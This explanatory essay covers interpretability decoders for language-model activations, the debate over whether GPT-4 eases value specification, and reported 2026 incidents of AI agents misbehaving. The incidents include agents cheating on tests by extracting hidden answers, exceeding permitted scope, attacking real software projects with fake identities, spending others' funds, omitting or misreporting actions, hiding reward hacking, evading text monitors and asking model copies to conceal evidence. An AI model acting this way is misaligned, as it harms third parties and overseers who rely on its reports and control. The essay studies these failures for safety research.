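Training has two stages:

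1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that stop partway through and writes down what a language model would need to keep track of at that point. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. The score reaches about 0.3 to 0.4.
2. The verbaliser writes its own descriptions. Training makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the errors smaller still. The score rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

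The results include content that no brain decoder in the table could return. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet's first line, ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. The model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, which suggests that the description had captured something like a plan.

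In another experiment, a system prompt stated that the model would be rewarded for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the activations to match, the model gave more odd numbers. None of the other decoders has come as close to detecting an incentive. However, small changes to the prompt affected whether the model chose even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through the public version of the model.

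The descriptions also contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about names or details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several points in the passage. They therefore recommend reading the descriptions for repeated themes. More training improved the reconstructions but didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

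In the summer of 2026, other researchers tested how much the descriptions depend on Claude's initial summaries. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small and old model, using 20,000 documents. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new passages. It rated 21% of the claims as plausible after the first stage of training but only 7.6% after the second, even though the reconstruction score had reached 0.70 by then.

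The researchers also started one autoencoder from summaries that Claude had deliberately made implausible. It finished with almost the same score, 0.68, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. Training did remove some nonsense. When every initial summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the call disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps, presumably because it didn't help with reconstruction.

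These percentages probably understate what larger systems can do. In the original tests on Claude Opus 4.6, which used a different judge, 64% of claims about themes were supported, compared with 28% of claims about named people and things and 24% of claims about details. Reconstruction scores are a poor guide to how informative the descriptions are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had lower reconstruction scores than those for two smaller Claude models, but did best on four of their five tests of informativeness.

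One possible remedy is to reward true claims directly. In an experiment with a newer model, Qwen 3.6-27B, a researcher gave the verbaliser extra reward when the names and numbers in its description occurred in the passage. The proportion of names and numbers that did so rose from 12% to 42%, while the reconstruction score stayed at about 0.42, so the false details were evidently not needed for that level of reconstruction. But the check only matches words, so a verbaliser could score well by copying names without describing anything the network did with them.

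### Why a good reconstruction can go with a wrong reading

If V is the verbaliser and R is the reconstructor, the score depends only on how close R(V(h)) is to h. Suppose we alter V so that it writes "mouse" wherever it would have written "rabbit", and "rabbit" wherever it would have written "mouse". We also alter R so that it reverses the exchange before doing anything else. If π stands for the exchange, then:

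R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The reconstruction is the same, so the score is too, but the descriptions are now wrong about every rabbit and mouse. The same is true of any swap that the reconstructor can reverse, including one between "harmful" and "harmless".

In practice, such an exchange is unlikely because training starts from sensible summaries, but the score doesn't prevent it. In early runs without those initial summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes got garbled text from the verbaliser while the score went up.

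They also checked for codes hidden in the wording by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the reconstructor was using the ordinary content of the descriptions. It doesn't show that the content was true, since these changes would preserve false claims as well as true ones.

The couplet experiment is better evidence. If "rabbit" in the descriptions had stood for mice, and "mouse" for rabbits, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" wouldn't have put a mouse in the poem. Unlike the reconstruction score, an intervention like this connects the words of a description to what the model does next. But each intervention tests only a few words, and somebody has to think of a change in behaviour that would reveal a mistake.

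A description can also score highly while leaving out the most important information. Suppose the difference between harmful and harmless requests accounts for 1% of the variation in a model's activations. A verbaliser that never mentions harm, and so gives the reconstructor no information about it, loses only 0.01 from its score. But that information could be the only part of the description that is useful to someone checking whether an AI is safe.

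Claims about the input are easy to check against the passage, but it's much harder to check a claim about the model itself, such as that it has recognised a situation as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to make them more realistic and found that the descriptions tended to mention tests less often. They also shifted the model's activations towards or away from those it has when a prompt tells it that it is in a test, and the descriptions changed accordingly. So the descriptions probably track something like this recognition. The researchers don't claim that the number of mentions shows how strongly the model suspects a test. Whether an activation represents a test or merely correlates with one also depends on which theory of content is right.

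### How simple the decoders are

An activation oracle is a single program in that a researcher can use the same one for every question. But ten thousand separate procedures in one file would also count as a single program, so Bensinger's doubt is meaningful only if he had in mind an algorithm much simpler than a list of separate solutions.

A one-line formula adds an activation to an oracle, but the interpretation happens inside the oracle itself, a language model with between 8 and 70 billion adjustable values in the three openly available cases. That model had learned a great deal about language and the world before anyone trained it to read activations. It might use one general method for facts, instructions and plans, or thousands of special methods, each for a different type of content. Its answers don't show which, and to find out we would have to interpret the oracle's own activations.

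The part of Horikawa's program that turns scans into embeddings is simple, since it only adds up weighted numbers, but the program also needs one language model to supply the embeddings and another to suggest words. Horikawa kept the first step linear because a more powerful program can write a well-formed sentence about who did what to whom even if the scan contains information only about which objects were present. The sentence's structure then reflects what the program has learned about how such objects usually behave. The same concern applies to network decoders, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. A linear decoder is less likely to do this, but it may miss information that a network stores in a more complicated way.

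Each verbaliser has billions of values but reads only one layer of a model and, apparently, of the model's close relatives. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known errors in the way developers score answers, and to hide this. A verbaliser for a layer just before the middle of the network produced descriptions that mentioned these errors, which helped an automated investigator find the cause of the model's behaviour. Descriptions from a verbaliser for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases that the model had picked up from the errors, but not the errors as a general phenomenon, so someone who tried only that layer would have missed the explanation.

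A decoder that writes in English may also fail on contents that are hard to put into words. A model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it. The same could happen with an alien category like Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish". The decoder might return the closest English description, and the reader couldn't tell from the description that it was only an approximation.

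## From understanding a command to carrying it out

Suppose the programmers of a seed AI have a system that can work out what people mean. How much this helps them depends on what the system does with the knowledge. It could do any of the following:

- Represent what the speaker meant. Some internal state distinguishes a mother who comes out of the fire alive from one who comes out dead.
- Tell other people what the speaker meant, accurately enough for them to use the answer. If a programmer asks whether the speaker would accept an explosion as a rescue, the system says no.
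- Act on what the speaker meant. It brings the mother down the stairs.

A system can do one of these without the others. A con artist can represent and describe exactly what his victim wants while doing something else. A guide dog gets its owner safely across the road but can't tell anyone where the owner wanted to go. Bensinger's main worry about route A was that a machine might know what we meant without acting on it. When language models arrived, people began to argue about whether he and his colleagues had also expected a usable description of our values to be hard to get.

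### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, released that year, should make MIRI's writers more optimistic. He accepted that Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their colleague Nate Soares had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. But he thought they had also predicted difficulty with a separate problem, which they called value identification. This means producing an explicit function that measures how good any outcome is, in a form programmers could connect to a planner.

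Barnett found evidence for this in their earlier work. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He had also written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy.

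GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it generally did what people intended instead of what they literally typed. Anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and read the answer. Barnett thought this was much more useful than knowledge hidden inside a machine that might lie about it or say nothing. He concluded that GPT-4 was probably on the way to providing a value function about as good as an average person's judgement.

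The programmers would no longer have to write the U in the expected utility formula themselves. A few lines of code could send a description of each outcome to the language model and use its rating as U(o). If the user of the Outcome Pump had been able to do this, the model would have rated the future in which the gas main explodes as terrible. Yudkowsky had concluded that a safe wish must contain a whole human morality. On Barnett's view, a short wish could supply much of that morality by referring to a trained model.

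Barnett argued only that one part of the problem looked easier than it had before. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that making AI safe would be easy.

### The replies from MIRI's writers

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected superintelligences to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He had stressed the complexity of human values because it makes them harder to put into an AI's *preferences*. Programmers might get a safe goal right by luck if it contained only one bit of information, but a goal with many details leaves much more to go wrong. He compared a model that predicts our values well to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which might help a little but aren't what the inventor is missing.

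Bensinger objected that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good. He said this had always been possible, and nobody thought it solved a large part of the problem. He wanted a specific example of how good language skills would make a superintelligence safer. One reader suggested that developers could make systems reason in text so people could check the reasoning. Bensinger welcomed the example but doubted that it solved a major part of the problem.

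Soares thought Barnett was asking for the wrong ability. A model may know that you should call for help if a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, without being able to identify goals that would still be good if a powerful optimiser pursued them as far as possible.

Suppose, for example, that a language model rates 99.99% of plans correctly but gives top marks to one disastrous plan in every 10,000. If a person asks it to choose among 10 plans, there is about a 0.1% chance that any of them is one of these disasters. If a planner uses the same model to search through 100,000 plans, there is a 99.995% chance that it finds at least one, and it may well choose that plan because of its high rating. So Barnett's standard of an average person's judgement might be good enough for an assistant that considers a few ordinary plans, but not for anything like the Outcome Pump.

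Soares added that ordinary people can't directly state a goal that is safe to optimise either. He thought sufficiently careful people could specify one indirectly, by having the machine work out what they would endorse. But he expected much worse results if the machine relied on a language model's account of human reflection, because small flaws in that account would compound.

### Two meanings of "human values"

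Another participant suggested that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant what people tell you when you ask what they value or what they would do in some situation. GPT-4 can answer such questions about as well as a random person. MIRI's writers meant something closer to what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if we knew more and had thought about it longer. Working that out would take new moral ideas, and the participant thought finding them was about as hard as making original discoveries in science. He also wasn't sure the idea was coherent. Conitzer's Council for the ants illustrates this doubt.

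Barnett replied that Yudkowsky had recommended starting with machines that carry out limited tasks. Arbital had described it as difficult to explain even to those machines that they should do a task like curing cancer without killing patients or causing other side effects. Barnett seems right that GPT-4 was progress on this problem, at least compared with anything available in 2018.

Both sides made concessions. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues granted that neither Yudkowsky nor the colleague had expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people at science in general. Soares agreed that one possible reason for pessimism, that an AI might develop with very little exposure to humanity, doesn't apply to language models. Barnett said there was little evidence about how hard it would be to make an AI care about our values.

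The participants didn't settle whether GPT-4's good behaviour was evidence that it cared about human preferences. One critic asked how Yudkowsky could know that GPT-4 only predicted those preferences and didn't share them. This is hard to tell from a conversation, because a model can give a helpful reply just by predicting one. Another participant thought current models did care about our preferences, and that the real problem was making much more powerful systems care robustly.

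Agents provide a better test because they use software tools and may work for hours. Researchers can compare what an agent says about an action with whether it takes the action.

### Cheating, and going beyond the permitted scope

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, gave software tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

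The cheating made it almost impossible to measure the model's ability, which METR estimates as the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 if it counted as success. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable. The program that scored the tasks often couldn't distinguish doing a task as intended from merely passing its test, much as the Outcome Pump couldn't distinguish a rescue from an explosion.

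METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect how often models cheat, so unclear rules may explain some of these results. But a year earlier, it had reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated on tasks and, when asked, said this wasn't what the user wanted.

OpenAI found a related problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. In some tests, it also didn't accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation, and the company shelved it.

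The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated hacking exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack that the exercises did not allow, planting malicious code in software the target relies on. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. In some tests, GPT-6 Astra continued after the researchers had told it that anything not listed as in scope was off limits. AISI had switched off OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have acted differently because it suspected a simulation.

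In July 2026, some of AISI's other tests affected real people. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. *Yapay zeka saldırıdan vazgeçmedi* (2026), by the Turkish broadcaster NTV, describes the most serious case. Mythos 5 couldn't make progress by the permitted methods, so it turned to a software project that it thought was connected with the test but that belonged to independent developers. It tried to get them to accept malicious code and used fake identities to vouch for it. The attack failed because the developers refused.

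Agents also exceed the authority users give them when doing ordinary jobs. Researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that this happened in 19.2% of cases, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026).

### Indifference, misreading or unused knowledge

An agent that oversteps a limit may not care about it, may have misread it, or may know about it but not use that knowledge when it acts. These explanations predict different things about what the agent will say and do.

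| Explanation | If someone asks about the action | If someone makes the limit clearer |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | The agent says it isn't allowed | It carries on |
| Misread scope | The agent says it is allowed | It stops |
| Unused knowledge | The agent says it isn't allowed | It stops if this gets it to apply what it knows |

Misreading explains one of Anthropic's own incidents quite well. During a cybersecurity exercise, Claude attacked an unrelated third party's systems. SecurityWeek reports that the model treated these systems as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning and raised the possibility that they weren't in only 1%. When asked afterwards, Claude consistently said it had believed its actions were sanctioned. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for three earlier incidents, in which Claude wrongly assumed that everything it could reach was in scope. The latest model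 involved stopped once it recognised that it was on the real internet. An older one sometimes carried on after seeing evidence of this, which is harder to explain as a misreading.

A model can also misread evidence in a way that helps it finish its task. Anthropic concluded that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. If these were only honest mistakes, we would expect Claude to err in the other direction too, sometimes leaving alone a system it had permission to attack. If nearly all its mistakes made the task easier to finish, the goal of finishing probably influenced how it read the evidence.

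Mythos 5 seems to have had knowledge that it didn't use. Anthropic and AISI replayed parts of its attack without giving it real tools or internet access. When researchers asked directly, the model said the action could be harmful, but when they let it continue the task in the same circumstances, it could still carry on with the attack. Dir.bg's *AI модел продължил кибератака въпреки предупреждения за вреда на хора*, a Bulgarian news report, adds that the model's reasoning often didn't mention possible harm.

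The model's behavior looks more like indifference to the harm than a failure to notice it, since reminders had little effect. NTV reports that in one of Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 gave up the attack only 5% of the time after a message told it that it was dealing with real people. AISI likewise found that saying the target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't reduce the rate of attacks.

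However, the replays may exaggerate how indifferent the model was. They began partway through an attack, and a language model given a record of its own earlier actions may tend to continue them. In one set of replays that began late in the attack, it continued 98% of the time. The model might also have suspected, correctly, that it was in a replay and no real people were involved. Even for the original incident, AISI says in its technical paper, which the programmer Willison quotes on his blog, that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

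The clearest signs of indifference come from cases where a model noticed a limit while working. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, arguing that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes another OpenAI model that needed test cryptocurrency, which had no monetary value, to finish a training task. The model searched for accounts it could open with publicly known recovery phrases and found one that held enough. It wondered whether using the funds was ethical, decided they were effectively abandoned, and spent some of them. It left the source of the funds out of its final report.

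OpenAI said that this model had relied on its own judgement about likely harm instead of getting the account holder's permission. It considered whether anyone would lose out, so it wasn't indifferent to everything that might matter to the owner, but it apparently gave no weight to the owner's lack of consent. Bensinger had warned in his sixth point that a machine might treat our unspoken intentions this way.

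Other experiments suggest that agents aren't totally indifferent to instructions. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* describes *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study of about 7,500 runs with four coding products. When the researchers removed one sentence about getting the user's consent, Claude Code went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs, up from 0%. An agent that ignored instructions would have overstepped just as often either way. Claude Code seems to have followed the limit when the prompt stated it, and to have given it less weight when it had to infer it.

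The study also found large differences between products. Three of them, including Claude Code, overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. OpenHands, which relies on asking permission before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Changing the language model inside a product shifted the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points. A developer can therefore reduce overstepping by changing the software around a model, without changing the model's understanding or goals.

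No single explanation covers all these cases, and what a model says afterwards is weak evidence for any explanation. SmarterArticles reports that Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete but not to act until she told it to. It began deleting emails. When she asked if it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it." But her inbox was too big for the model's working memory, and the agent seems to have lost the instruction when it condensed the material. If so, it hadn't knowingly ignored her, and it may have claimed to remember only because her question told it what the instruction was. Similarly, when o3 said that cheating wasn't what the user wanted, this showed that it could judge the matter when asked, but not that it had considered the user's wishes while it was cheating.

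A model's written reasoning during the task is better evidence, and Barnett's side can claim it as a practical benefit of language skills. Investigators could study these incidents partly because the models had reasoned in words people can read. But AISI warns that models like Mythos 5 may make a harmful action sound acceptable in their reasoning, so a monitor that relies only on the text could miss the harm.

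### Rules in plain language

Despite these failures, developers now use something close to route A. They describe in ordinary language how a model should behave and use the description to train it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude explains the reasons for many of the values and priorities it sets out. OpenAI's Model Spec covers, among other things, whose instructions a model should follow when the person talking to it, a business using it and OpenAI want different things.

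Reading such a document isn't enough to make a model follow it. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, the researchers trained a model on written principles in two stages:

1. The model answered a request, criticised its own answer by the standard of one of the principles, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model to produce the rewritten answers.
2. The model wrote pairs of answers to new requests, and a language model judged which answer in each pair fitted a principle better. The researchers then used these judgements in place of human rankings to train a reward model.

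OpenAI has also trained models to recall the relevant parts of its rules and reason about them before they answer.

Developers can write "don't deceive the user" in these documents without defining deception in code, because the model supplies a meaning for "deceive" from the text it has already learned from. This is the main attraction of route A. But developers also decide for themselves that honesty, privacy and human oversight matter, and write this down, rather than just telling the model to satisfy human preferences and leaving it to work out the rest. That part is closer to route C, though they now do it in English.

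This mixture avoids some of the trouble with the order "satisfy my preferences", since a rule against deceiving people still applies even if their preferences are unclear or could be changed. But it brings back the problem Yudkowsky illustrated with the burning building. The writers can't anticipate every case, so the model has to fill the gaps with its own understanding of what they meant.

### What training takes over from the first code

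A language model learns English before anyone gives it a command, so programmers no longer have to code its initial understanding of commands or write a definition of Friendliness that they barely understand themselves.

The words of a constitution can't by themselves make a model act on what it understands. The training program does that, and if its scores don't match the constitution's intended meaning, the model learns to do what the scores reward.

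For example, suppose that a rule tells an agent to stay within its permitted scope. In an invented set of training tasks, the agent completes 50% of the tasks if it obeys the rule and 95% if it breaks it. It earns 1 point for each completed task, but nothing if the grader catches it breaking the rule. If the grader catches a proportion d of the violations, the average scores are:

Stay in scope: 0.50

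Go out of scope: 0.95 × (1 − d)

Going out of scope earns more when d is below about 0.47. Training would then teach the agent to break the rule, even though the rule is clear and the agent understands it. It would also favour behaviour that makes a violation harder to catch, such as leaving it out of the final report.

The developers could subtract a point whenever the grader catches a violation. Going out of scope would then earn more only if d were below about 0.23. But the grader also sometimes penalises permitted actions by mistake, so a heavy penalty may teach the agent to give up too easily. OpenAI seems to have run into this trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task but worse at staying in scope. Jain said it was difficult to balance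 keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles.

The grader may be a language model too, and its reading of the rule then determines what the new model learns. If it counts any action as in scope unless somebody has expressly forbidden it, it will approve the excuse that GPT-6 Astra gave, and training will make that excuse more common. An imperfect grader can therefore introduce the same kind of error that Bensinger expected in a hand-coded test for Friendliness.

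Developers can retrain a model that turns out badly, which Bensinger's programmers could not do. The self-improving machine he feared would reject such a correction, but today's models can't make that decision on their own. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI will keep the same base model, look for the cause of the problems, and use training that rewards the correct behaviour.

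Retraining only helps with faults that the developers have found. OpenAI discovered the use of the cryptocurrency account on 25 September 2026, three months after it happened. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see. It praised OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR also said it might worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Anthropic has reported that newer Claude models are less likely to continue Mythos 5's attack, but AISI points out that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so a better result could mean either that the model has improved or that it has recognised the test.

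A superintelligence can't help write the code that first creates it, but developers can use today's models to help build the next ones. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. People still supervise this work, and they can test much of the code by running it. It is harder to test whether a model that writes training examples or grades answers understands "in scope" as they do. The model may also recognise a violation and deliberately let it pass. METR says the incidents OpenAI shared with it included attempts to get another copy of a model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.
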